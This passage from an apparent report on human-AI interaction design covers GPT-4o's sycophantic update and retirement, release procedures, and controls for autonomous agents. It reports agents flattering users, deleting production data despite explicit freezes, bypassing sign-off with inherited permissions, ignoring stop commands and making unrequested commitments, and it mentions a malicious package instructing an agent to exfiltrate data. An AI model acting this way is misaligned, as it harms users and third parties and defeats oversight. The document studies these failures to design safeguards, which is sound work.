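OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports of the model supporting delusions and destructive ideas. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to reduce the harm quickly, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. The full rollback took about 24 hours.

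OpenAI's update to GPT‑4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One rewarded the model for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and others involved memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the reward that had been limiting sycophancy. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback.

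Before OpenAI released the update, its automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the company released the update because users had reacted well. Those reactions were a poor guide to sycophancy, because people who enjoy flattery will approve of a flattering model. A trial with more users would only have measured their approval more precisely.

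The company also had not announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes gave little detail. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the measured results look good. It also promised to announce subtle changes, list known limitations, and in some cases let volunteers try a model first. These are sensible responses, and they amount to a late adoption of G14 (update and adapt cautiously) and G18 (notify users about changes).

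### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that there was no transition period and that existing GPT-4o chats would open in GPT-5. Within days, chief executive Sam Altman agreed to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers (Willison, 2025). On 12 August he announced its return for all paying users and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

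On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. It said that newer models now had more of the warmth and creativity that people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage understates demand among people who could choose it. *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (Thurrott, 2026) notes that only paying subscribers could select a model, so most of the users counted had no way to choose GPT-4o.

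People objected to losing the model for different reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign. About 27% expressed an attachment to the model, for example as a companion. Others described work that depended on it, including prompts and routines they had spent a long time refining, and paying customers resented losing the choice. Posts from a campaign don't represent users in general, but they show that some users may not accept a replacement even if it is more capable. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own copies before it disappeared.

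Attachment can also be a reason to retire a model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which makes the strength of a protest a poor measure of whether the model is good for the protesters. But a good reason to retire a model does not justify short notice unless the model is doing serious harm. OpenAI did not present the 2026 retirement as an emergency, and it kept GPT-4o available to developers. The fifteen days' notice it gave was hard to reconcile with Altman's promise.

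### How much notice developers give

| Product and model | Notice before removal | Provision for existing users |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, GPT-4o (August 2025) | None | Restored for paying users after protests |
| ChatGPT, GPT-4o (February 2026) | 15 days | Business customers kept it inside their custom assistants until 3 April |
| ChatGPT, GPT-5 Instant and Thinking (February 2026) | About three months | Enterprise customers had six extra days |
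| GitHub Copilot Chat, GPT-4o (August 2025) | 90 days | GitHub named GPT-4.1 as the replacement |

The last row comes from GitHub's *Deprecation of GPT-4o in Copilot Chat* (2025). GitHub announced the removal on 8 May and removed the model on 6 August, the day before OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT with no warning. Removing a model may be easier in programmers' tools, since fewer people form attachments to them, but a chat product could still give a similar notice period.

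Organisations generally get better terms than individuals. OpenAI lets organisations with Enterprise or Edu accounts switch on selected older models for a limited time while they adapt, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. The company promises advance notice of retirements to developers who use its models through its programming interface, but its help page on retiring GPT-4o gives no minimum notice period.

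Developers can also pin their product to a *snapshot*, a dated version that does not change. This protects most reliably against unexpected updates, but only if the version they want exists as a snapshot. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) notes that the latest snapshot of GPT-4o dates from November 2024. OpenAI has not released a snapshot of the later version that many ChatGPT users knew, so even a developer with full access could not reproduce it exactly.

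### A release procedure

G14 and G18 lack the detail a team needs on the day of an update. The following steps apply them to the scheduling assistant. The numbers in the steps are suggestions.

| Step | What the team does | Reason to stop or go back |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test cases | Runs both versions several times on the same 500 messages | The new version fails on an important message that the old one handled reliably |
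| Gradual rollout | Gives the new version to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone | A new kind of error appears, or users correct more entries |
| Notice | Explains what will behave differently and what to check | Test readers can't say what has changed |
| Rollback | Keeps the old version ready and rehearses the switch | The rehearsal fails |
| Access to the old version | Lets users switch back for three months | The old version has a serious safety fault |
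| Retirement | Names the date and the replacement three months ahead | The replacement still fails at common tasks |

The *fixed test cases* should include many messages that the old version got right, since only those can reveal regressions. If the new version gets 300 such messages right without a failure, the true rate of breakage is probably below 1%, because at a rate of 1% all 300 would pass only about 5% of the time. If the model's answers vary, each message should be run more than once. In Cacioli's comparison, single runs missed 42% of the questions on which performance had reliably changed and flagged 25% of those on which it had not. The test should also cover behaviour with no right answer, such as the length of draft replies and how readily the assistant agrees with the user. OpenAI's automated tests had a gap of this kind in April 2025.

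During a *gradual rollout*, each person should stay on one version, because someone who switches between two from day to day can't learn the weak points of either. A rare but serious fault may not show up in the overall error count. If users receive 10,000 suggestions in a week and 3% are wrong, there are about 300 errors, and chance alone can easily move that total by 17 either way. A new fault that affects one suggestion in a thousand adds only 10, so the team has to read a sample of the errors and look for unfamiliar kinds. It should also compare the new version's users with similar people still on the old one, since a holiday week can change the error rate by itself.

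A notice should describe how the system will behave, for example: "From Monday, the assistant can book recurring meetings. It sometimes gets the end date wrong, so check it before you confirm." If the new model tends to book half-hour meetings, the team should first try to keep each user's usual meeting length, because preserving a habit is better than announcing a change to it.

Showing users how an update changes a system's behavior may work better than describing the change. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people trained a simple game-playing agent by correcting its moves. After each round, most participants watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw them play on the board they had just corrected, and a second group saw them on a board where the two versions' scores differed most. When an update had made the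 agent worse overall, 42.0% of the first group chose correctly, compared with 72.7% of the second. People tended to assume that their corrections had helped, and watching the agent on a familiar board did little to change that. Yet the first group rated their demonstrations higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent.

The agent moved around a small grid, and the researchers could calculate which board would be most revealing. For the scheduling assistant, the fixed test cases can supply revealing examples. The notice could show one message that the two versions process differently, with both results. It should include an example where the new version does worse, if there is one, because showing only improvements would strengthen the assumption that updates always help.

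*Rollback* has to cover what the new version has already done. Restoring the old model doesn't withdraw invitations that the new one sent, so the team needs a list of affected entries and a way to tell their owners. Returning to the old model is also an update and can introduce errors. In tests by Yu and colleagues, moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 turned 6.7% of grades from right to wrong, and moving back did the same to 21.8%. People who have adapted to the new model may also be worse off after a rollback, so it does the least damage in the first few days, before they have changed their habits.

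Keeping the old version available gives people time to compare it with the new one on their own work. Running both costs money, and the old model may fall behind on security, so the team should set an end date from the start. When setting that date, it should measure use among people who can choose the old version, and ask those who still use it what they need it for. A small group that relies on the old version for work may have a stronger claim to keeping it than a large group that never changed the setting.

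### Are predictable errors better than fewer random ones?

Zhu and colleagues advise designers to put consistent behaviour ahead of accuracy. Their main evidence is a 2020 game experiment by Daronnat and co-workers, in which people with more predictable agents performed better, trusted the agents more and found the task less demanding. The researchers controlled the agents' performance to isolate the effect of predictability, so the result shows only that predictable errors are better than the same amount of unpredictable error. Before a team holds back a more accurate model, it needs to know whether predictable errors are also better than fewer errors.

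An update that reduces errors can still make an assistant worse for some users. Suppose an assistant that books meetings from emails gets 10 of every 100 messages wrong, all of them among the 12 that name two days. A user who knows this can check those 12 and catch every error. The new version gets only 4 wrong, but with no visible pattern, so the user has to check all 100 or accept the 4 errors. This user is better off with the old version if a wrong booking is more than three times as bad as a check, which is likely for client meetings, since opening an email takes a few seconds. A user who has never noticed the pattern is better off with the new version, which lets through 4 errors instead of 10.

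*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that the number of errors matters even when they follow a pattern. In the experiment, 577 people saw an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, always among either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task with a 50-cent reward. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Failing at simple diagrams, which people might find strange, lowered bids by only one or two cents compared with failing at complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. No group saw random failures, so the experiment can't measure how much predictability is worth.

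Zhu and colleagues' advice is therefore too strong as a general rule. It holds best for errors that users can see, have learned to expect and can correct easily. Sycophancy meets none of these conditions. A model that always takes the user's side is consistent, but users can't compensate for a bias they mistake for good advice. Consistency also doesn't help other people affected by an error, such as a client who receives someone else's private notes in an invitation. Zhu and colleagues add that very rigid behaviour can make an agent less likeable.

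Compatibility and safety conflict less than they might seem to. The compatibility score is based only on cases the old model got right, so repairing an old fault never lowers it. The two conflict when testing and advance notice delay a safety repair, or when the same release includes unrelated changes. If the assistant has been putting private notes into invitations, every week of gradual rollout exposes more people. The team should run the invitation cases from the fixed test set, release that repair by itself on the day it is ready, and tell users the same day. The new model, which changes meeting lengths and tone, can be released later, after the full procedure.

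## Controls for systems that act on their own

When the scheduling assistant only suggests meetings, a wrong suggestion has no effect until the user accepts it. When it acts as an agent, it might read Dana's email, move two other appointments, write to five people and book a room before the user next opens the calendar. If it misread the day, it has already sent five people the wrong date, and one of them may have bought a train ticket.

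The 2019 guidelines contain little about this problem because Amershi and colleagues found few uses of their draft rule about telling users when to take control and merged it into G10.

### Reported incidents at low and high autonomy

Wang and colleagues studied how failures change when agents do more between points of human involvement. They searched two public collections of AI incidents by product name, tag and title. The collections held 3,754 records in June 2026. Removing duplicates and cases without a real failure between a deployed system and the people around it left 695 incidents. Two researchers sorted a random 200 of these into types of failure, and the team revised the types over more than sixteen rounds, ending with 12.

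The study defines an agent broadly enough to include chatbots and voice assistants. It classifies 453 incidents as low autonomy, meaning that a person was involved in each of the system's contributions. In the other 242, the system took the lead, and people only delegated, approved or observed. One incident can involve several types of failure.

| Type of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Share at high autonomy |
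|---|---|---|---|
| No timely intervention | 6 | 54 | 90% |
| Overextension of delegated authority | 16 | 28 | 64% |
| Limited visibility | 19 | 19 | 50% |
| No effective repair | 22 | 20 | 48% |
| Insufficient control | 45 | 36 | 44% |
| Failed intervention or handoff | 25 | 17 | 40% |
| Boundary violation (doing more than the user asked) | 170 | 91 | 35% |
| Unclear agent role | 63 | 25 | 28% |
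| Undetected failure | 114 | 38 | 25% |
| Behavioural drift | 43 | 13 | 23% |
| Unclear provenance of information | 184 | 40 | 18% |
| Unhealthy dependency | 49 | 5 | 9% |

High-autonomy cases make up 35% of the whole collection, so the first few rows stand out. "No timely intervention" means people could see the problem but had no real chance to stop it. In one case, a coding agent took about nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS.

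Every type of failure occurred at both levels of autonomy, and Wang and colleagues conclude that autonomy changes the form of a failure more than its type. In one boundary violation, a student asked an image generator for a more professional headshot, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. In another, a journalist asked an agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31.

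Like the figures for dependence, these counts are not rates, and the collections favour severe cases, consumer products and events that English-language journalists covered. A check of 280 records that the search had passed over found 23 that qualified, which suggests that the search missed about 230 more in the two collections, or a quarter of all qualifying cases.

The comparison between levels has further weaknesses. Most high-autonomy incidents are recent, so some differences may come from newer products. The finding that no type was unique to high autonomy partly reflects the method, since two thirds of the cases behind the list had low autonomy. The figure of 54 out of 60 also follows partly from the definition, because high autonomy means nobody is involved at each step.

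In many of the incidents, users could hand over a task or switch the whole system off, but had few controls in between. They needed to be able to limit the agent before it started, see what it was doing, stop it and undo the result.

### Limits that software enforces

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database even though the company's founder had put it under an explicit freeze and repeatedly told it not to change anything. Wang and colleagues point out that a prohibition in a prompt is only a request, which the agent weighs against its other instructions. Enforced permissions don't depend on the model's decision, because the software that carries out the agent's commands blocks the forbidden ones.

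| Instruction in a prompt | Enforced limit |
|---|---|
| "Don't delete any appointments" | The assistant's account can add calendar entries but not delete them |
| "Only write to people I know" | The mail server blocks its messages to addresses outside the contact list |
| "Don't spend more than $50" | It pays with a card that has a $50 limit |
| "Stay out of my medical folder" | Its account cannot open that folder |

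*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype of an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. The agent runs code in an isolated container, and its browser does not share the user's logins. Users can also list the websites it may visit, and it then needs explicit approval to visit any other site.

Enforced limits fail when an agent uses a person's permissions. In December 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. This let it bypass the two-person sign-off for production changes, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The agent should have had its own account, with fewer permissions than the engineer's. In the PocketOS case, the agent used an access token that was issued for managing web domains but also allowed it to delete production data. Teams should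 therefore test what a credential allows instead of assuming that it is limited to its intended use.

Narrow permissions also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, notes that each new capability needs its own configuration when the agent runs in isolation. Users who tire of this work tend to grant too much access. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of active users of the command-line version had written standing rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

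Even a well-chosen permission only restricts the kind of action. An assistant that may write to Dana can still send her the wrong date.

### Plans, progress and logs

A user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent to clean up a desktop. The user could not see which files the agent was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared.

A plan can reveal such a mistake before it happens. Magentic-UI writes its plan as a list of steps in ordinary language, which the user can edit and must accept before work begins. A plan written as a program would be more flexible but harder for most people to read. During the task, the interface shows a progress bar and a live view of the agent's browser, and collapses the details of finished steps.

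An accurate plan can still hide the danger. "Tidy the files on the desktop" describes the step that removed the photographs. A better plan specifies what will change, such as "Delete 340 files in six folders, including Family Photos." If the agent does not yet know which files it will delete, the plan should include a pause after the agent lists them.

Users also need to see what an agent is about to do. In another incident, an attacker got into the dashboard of a trading agent and queued instructions to move funds. Nobody noticed the instructions until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency was gone.

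People may not check an agent's work even when they can see it. Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour each, with three tasks running at once. One participant noticed that the agent was not taking aquarium prices from the official website, but trusted the result anyway. Another said that watching the agent the whole time would defeat the purpose of having one. Some found its text too wordy, and two had trouble working out what had happened in a task they came back to.

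A scheduling assistant's log should begin with a short list of effects, such as "Moved 2 meetings, wrote to 5 people, booked 1 room." The user can open each item to see the details. The software that carries out the actions should write this log, because a summary by the model could leave out the action that went wrong.

### A halt that works from any device

An alignment director at Meta watched an OpenClaw agent start deleting emails from her Gmail inbox. She sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but the agent carried on. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

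The model has to interpret a stop command sent as a chat message, so a halt button should instead act on the software that runs the agent and cut off its access to the user's accounts. The button should work from any device where the user is signed in and halt any other agents that the first one has started. The user then needs to know what the button could not stop, such as email invitations already sent.

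A halt only helps if someone notices the problem in time, and nobody could have reacted within the nine seconds of the PocketOS deletion. Designers can give people more time to react by limiting the agent's speed. Suppose the assistant has 40 invitations to send and may send only one a minute. If the user takes three minutes to spot the wrong date and halt the assistant, about three people get a wrong invitation instead of 40.

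Stopping a task halfway can also do harm. If the assistant has cancelled the Thursday meeting but not yet sent the Friday invitations, a halt leaves everyone without a meeting. The screen that confirms the halt should list such unfinished work and offer to complete or reverse it.

Users often want to redirect an agent rather than end the task. Magentic-UI lets them pause the agent, take over its browser and hand control back. Participants used these controls when the agent was slow or made mistakes, such as searching for hotels on a blog instead of a travel site. Four of the 12 participants wanted to return to an earlier step, change it and rerun the task from there, because they had not been watching when the error happened.

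### Backups, drafts and delays

Google's Antigravity agent deleted a user's entire drive partition while clearing the cache of a single project. The command it used bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed. Wang and colleagues conclude that designers have to decide in advance which actions the agent may take and in what form. They cannot add an undo function afterwards, since undoing an action depends on what it left intact.

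| Method | Use in the scheduling assistant | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | It saves a copy of the calendar before each task | The copy cannot restore what other people have done in response |
| Draft | It prepares invitations, and the user sends them | The user has to read and send each one |
| Delay | It holds each invitation for ten minutes | The delay is wasted if nobody looks, and it slows urgent messages |

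The PocketOS agent deleted the backups together with the database, so backups should be stored where the agent's account cannot access them. For files, the simplest protection is to move deleted files to a recycle bin that only the user can empty.

Effects on other people are the hardest to reverse. One agent, exploring a gym's booking system, removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore that person's place. The other member had no connection with the agent or its user and no way to object.

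Irreversible actions seem to be rare, so it is practical to treat them with special care. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, and a model classified only 0.8% of them as irreversible. At that rate, a task with 200 actions would contain one or two. But almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where tools usually keep old versions of files. The share would be much higher for an assistant that mainly writes to people.

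### Levels of autonomy

The designer also has to decide how often the agent should involve its user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes five levels by the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the scheduling assistant does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests times while the user arranges the meeting | Direct everything |
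| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the steps of a joint plan with the user | Edit the plan and take over any step |
| 3 | Consultant | Arranges the meeting and asks about preferences | Give feedback and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Asks only when it is stuck or before a consequential step | Approve or reject |
| 5 | Observer | Arranges everything and keeps a log | Switch it off in an emergency |

Such scales are much older than language models. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The framework uses the five newer levels to help companies sort their agents by risk.

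Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy need not match the model's ability, since even a limited agent can run unattended on a simple task. One product can also use several levels. The scheduling assistant might add travel time on its own, ask before writing to a client, and leave cancelling an interview to the user. The best level can also change within a task. Zhu and colleagues cite You and co-workers, who argue that agents should lead when introducing goals and people should lead when refining the result.

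Choosing a lower level of autonomy does not guarantee safety. Wang and colleagues object that all 12 types of failure occurred at low levels too. They also list ways an approval step can fail. The agent can skip it, as the one that bought the eggs did, or inherit someone's authority to pass it, as Kiro did. The step may also be missing for the one action that matters. A financial company's agent exported 45,000 customer records without needing a person's approval, after a request disguised as routine administration.

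People can also approve requests without reading them, which Feng and colleagues call rubber stamping and list as an open problem for level 4 agents. They also note that an agent that needs only a simple approval to act can be about as risky as one that acts alone. If the user approves every request, a level 4 agent differs from a level 5 agent in practice only in that it interrupts the user more often.

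### What people want to approve

Magentic-UI is designed to ask for approval only when an action could do lasting harm. Its developers labelled each type of action in advance as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval, and scrolling a page never does. The effect of clicking a button depends on the button, so for possibly irreversible actions like this, a language model assesses whether each case needs approval.

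In the study with 12 people, participants wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. Half of them thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, which is easy to reverse. Three found it excessive that the agent asked them to approve a plan they had just changed. Four wanted the option to correct an action, not just approve or reject it.

These preferences fit the scheduling assistant. A request such as "Allow calendar update?" leaves out what would change, so the user can't judge it. A better one is "Move Dana's meeting from Thursday to Friday at 3 and email her the change? You can't unsend the email." The buttons could be "Approve", "Change something" and "Don't do this". But the study was small, and people's opinions about approvals don't show how many harmful actions the approvals would stop.

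Participants were more open to questions about what they wanted. Five of the 12 would have liked more of these when a task was vague, such as a question about budget before restaurant recommendations. Two preferred several questions at once.

Mozannar and colleagues also measured how much occasional help improves an agent's work. Magentic-UI completed 30.3% of 162 research tasks alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had a written solution plan for each task, although it asked for help in only 10% of them. This gain probably overstates the benefit of occasional help. Few real users have a written solution to the task they are delegating, and the simulated user also commented on the agent's plans and supplied the final answer whenever the agent had none, which happened in 18% of tasks.

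### How people use approvals in practice

Anthropic's study of autonomy found that people change how they supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic's interpretation is that users move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

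The interpretation is plausible, but an interruption doesn't show that someone caught a harmful action. People most often interrupted to add technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The company acknowledges that experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it.

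Newer data from Anthropic, published in August 2026, suggest that people pay little attention to individual requests. Users approved 97% of requests to take a single action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. The high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most of those actions were probably harmless. Users may also have rejected some plans over differences of taste.

In an experiment, a research company had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task, and partway through it replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which a separate model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

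The testers would have added almost nothing to the automated check. They rejected 143 commands, and the check had blocked all but 6 of those. Using both would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943 out of 1,053.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason than real users to worry about a destructive command. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a product that interrupts people less. Its comparison of real sessions is weaker still, because it included only sessions that the company's safety systems had already flagged, and users had chosen for themselves between manual approval and the automated check. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

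The automated check also does worse on less obvious cases. In the company's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses the developers examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to clean up some work has not agreed to every deletion that might count as cleaning. The developers hide the agent's explanations from the check so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision.

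Anthropic made the automated check the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and announced in October that it would extend this to most of its Claude apps. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that the automated check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He wants more independent evidence on deliberate attacks. For example, a malicious software package could include instructions to download a second package that steals data, and the agent might follow them as a normal part of running its tests. Willison would rather run agents without access to data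 or tools that could do serious harm. Such enforced limits still protect the user when both the person and the automated check miss something.

### Reviewing 200 actions or 10

In an example with invented figures, an agent takes 200 actions, 2 of which are harmful. A person who reviews all 200 gets tired and catches only 30% of the harmful ones. If software flags 10 actions for review, the same person can check each one properly and catches 90% of the harmful actions among those 10.

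| What the person reviews | Harmful actions missed, on average |
|---|---|
| All 200 actions | 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 |
| 10 flagged actions, including both harmful ones | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 |
| 10 flagged actions, including one harmful one | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 |
| 10 flagged actions, including neither | 2.0 |

The benefit therefore depends mostly on the flagging. If the software flags each harmful action with probability *r*, the person misses 2 − 1.8*r* of them on average. This is fewer than the 1.4 they would miss when reviewing everything, as long as *r* is above one third. With software that flags 83%, as Anthropic's check did on the 52 real cases, they would miss about 0.5. The assumed 30% catch rate for someone reviewing everything is also generous. At the experiment's rate of 13.6%, they would miss 1.7.

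Flagging more actions makes the software less likely to miss a harmful one, but it leaves the reviewer less attention for each. If the software flags 40 actions, including both harmful ones, and the reviewer now catches only 60% of the harmful actions, the reviewer misses 0.8 of them on average. Choosing how many actions to flag means setting a threshold, as does deciding when the scheduling assistant should act, and the team needs measured catch rates to choose the number well.

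A team can also reduce the harm from actions the software fails to flag. If the software always flags irreversible actions, as Magentic-UI does, a backup should be able to undo any action it misses. This depends on the team labelling irreversible actions correctly.

### Purchases and messages in personal agents

Meta's Muse, which launched in September 2026, can shop, send emails and plan trips, according to Bell (2026) in *Meta reveals its AI agent*. Muse runs on a separate virtual machine for each user, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*. OpenAI launched its own personal agents, called Dots, the same month.

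Both companies ask the user to approve every purchase. Muse can keep comparing products after the user closes the app, but it must ask the user before it buys anything. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that it must ask even if the user has connected the shop and saved a payment method. The user gives separate permissions for connecting a shop, reading their inbox and paying.

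Dots pay through a digital wallet that OpenAI introduced in November, initially for Pro subscribers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) explains that the agent never has access to the actual card details and that each purchase requires a security check. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan.

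This is a sensible combination of an enforced limit and an approval. People make purchases far less often than a coding agent runs commands, so they are less likely to approve purchases out of habit. But a fingerprint shows only who approved a purchase, not whether they read the list of items. Habit could also become a bigger problem as use grows. In *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, Bonifacic (2026) reported that users would soon be able to control several Dots, which could mean more requests for each person. OpenAI expects people to delegate more of their purchases over time.

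An AI system's messages can cause trouble even when no payment is involved. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) describes how Matt Robb, who was selling a keyboard in Toronto, gave Muse standing permission to reply to messages on Facebook Marketplace. He expected it to ask again before anyone visited. Muse arranged a pickup at his building without his knowledge and implied that he was at home. He was away, and the buyer waited about 20 minutes before leaving without the keyboard.

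The permission in Robb's case covered a channel, but the risk came from what the message promised. "Yes, it's still available" and "Come to my home at six" both reply to a buyer, but only the second commits the seller to something. The scheduling assistant should similarly separate messages that give information from those that make a commitment, share an address or speak for the user on something new. It could send the first kind under a standing permission and ask before sending the second. Software will sometimes misclassify a message, so a short delay before sending would also help.

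### The cost of oversight

Anthropic argues against rules that would require people to approve every action an agent takes, because such rules create friction without necessarily improving safety. Its evidence supports removing approvals for routine actions, but not for rare and irreversible ones, where a single approval request takes little time and may prevent a serious loss.

In the invented example of 200 actions, the review time needed to prevent one harmful action can differ widely. If a quick look takes 10 seconds, reviewing all 200 actions takes 33 minutes and prevents 0.6 harmful actions on average, or 56 minutes for each one prevented. If a careful look takes a minute, reviewing only the 10 flagged actions takes 10 minutes. This prevents an average of 1.8 harmful actions if the software has flagged both harmful actions, or less than 6 minutes for each one prevented. If it has flagged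 only one, the average is 0.9, or about 11 minutes for each one prevented.

This calculation should also include other people's losses. Suppose a wrong invitation wastes 2 minutes of the user's time and 10 minutes for each of five guests, and a one-minute review catches 90% of wrong invitations. The review saves the user time only if more than 56% of invitations are wrong, but it saves time for the user and guests combined if more than about 2% are wrong. Users who consider only their own time will therefore review too little, so the developer should set a minimum level of review for messages that commit other people's time.

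## Testing a design against the guidelines

A team can test the scheduling assistant against the guidelines in three ways. Trained evaluators can inspect it, which takes a few days and shows whether the design follows a guideline. The team can also survey people, asking them to compare written descriptions of two versions, to find out whether they would want the design to follow it. To learn whether following the guideline leads to fewer wrong bookings, the team has to study how users behave over several weeks.

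### Heuristic evaluation step by step

This procedure combines the inspections by Amershi and colleagues in 2019 and Zhu and colleagues in 2026, with details added for the scheduling assistant.

1. Choose the guidelines that apply, and write down why the others don't. The workbook that Amershi and colleagues now offer with their guidelines helps a team to do this.
2. Find two or three evaluators who know both usability methods and this kind of product.
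3. Inspect the assistant as a new user, with an empty account, to see what it explains before its first booking.
4. Inspect it again as a returning user, with an account that holds several weeks of bookings and learned preferences.
5. Provoke errors with messages from the error audit, such as one that names two days. The 12 types of failure in agent incidents can serve as a second checklist.
6. For each guideline, record an example with a screenshot and rate it from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed).
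7. Compare the ratings only after everyone has finished, and settle disagreements by looking at the examples.

One evaluator is not enough. *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025), which tests language models as evaluators, cites an early study in which individuals found 20% to 50% of an interface's usability problems and groups of five found 55% to 90%. If each person's chance of finding a problem had been independent of the others', the groups would have found 67% to 97% (1 − 0.8⁵ and 1 − 0.5⁵). The lower figures suggest that evaluators tend to miss the same problems, so adding evaluators with different backgrounds helps more than adding similar ones. *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025) says small systems usually have three to five evaluators. Amershi and colleagues followed the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen's advice that two or three evaluators are enough if they also know the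 product.

Part of an invented record for the scheduling assistant might look like this:

| Guideline | Test | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G8: dismissal | Clear an unwanted suggestion | +2, one tap | +2, one tap | +2 |
| G9: correction | Change a wrong Thursday to Friday | +2, the calendar changed | −1, the invitation still said Thursday | −1 |
| G10: in doubt | Send a message about "Sam" when there are two | +2, it asked which Sam | −1, it asked in two of five attempts | −1 |

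Averaging the two ratings for G9 would give +0.5 and hide a fault that evaluator A acknowledged after seeing the invitation. The G10 row shows why evaluators should repeat each test.

### What the 2019 inspection found

Amershi and colleagues assigned each of 49 practitioners one feature of one of 20 products. The practitioners received an example of each guideline being followed and another of it being broken, then had a week to do about an hour's work. After removing duplicates and dealing with misunderstandings, the researchers had 785 responses: 313 applications of a guideline, 277 violations, 89 neutral examples and 106 judgements that a guideline did not apply.

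The counts show that the guidelines are relevant to many kinds of product and that popular products often break them. The counts don't measure how often this happens, because each practitioner chose which examples to report and could earn up to $20 extra for screenshots of them.

Some practitioners found G10 and G14 hard to judge in one session. Rating G10 (scope services when in doubt) requires knowing when the system is in doubt, which the interface may not show, and rating G14 (update and adapt cautiously) requires seeing the system change. Nobody reported an example of G10 in the two social networks or of G14 in the two activity trackers, so the paper's statement that every guideline appeared in every product category is slightly too strong. A team inspecting its own product can avoid both rating problems by showing evaluators the assistant's confidence in each message and letting them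 use the versions from before and after an update.

Evaluators also differ in what they notice. One saw no room for social bias in a navigation app, while another pointed out that users couldn't set their walking speed, so the app treated everyone as healthy. Evaluators confused one guideline with another in 56 cases, often mistaking G1 (what the system can do) for G11 (why it did something). Before rating anything, they should agree on an example of each guideline for the product they are testing.

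### The 2026 ratings of nine agents

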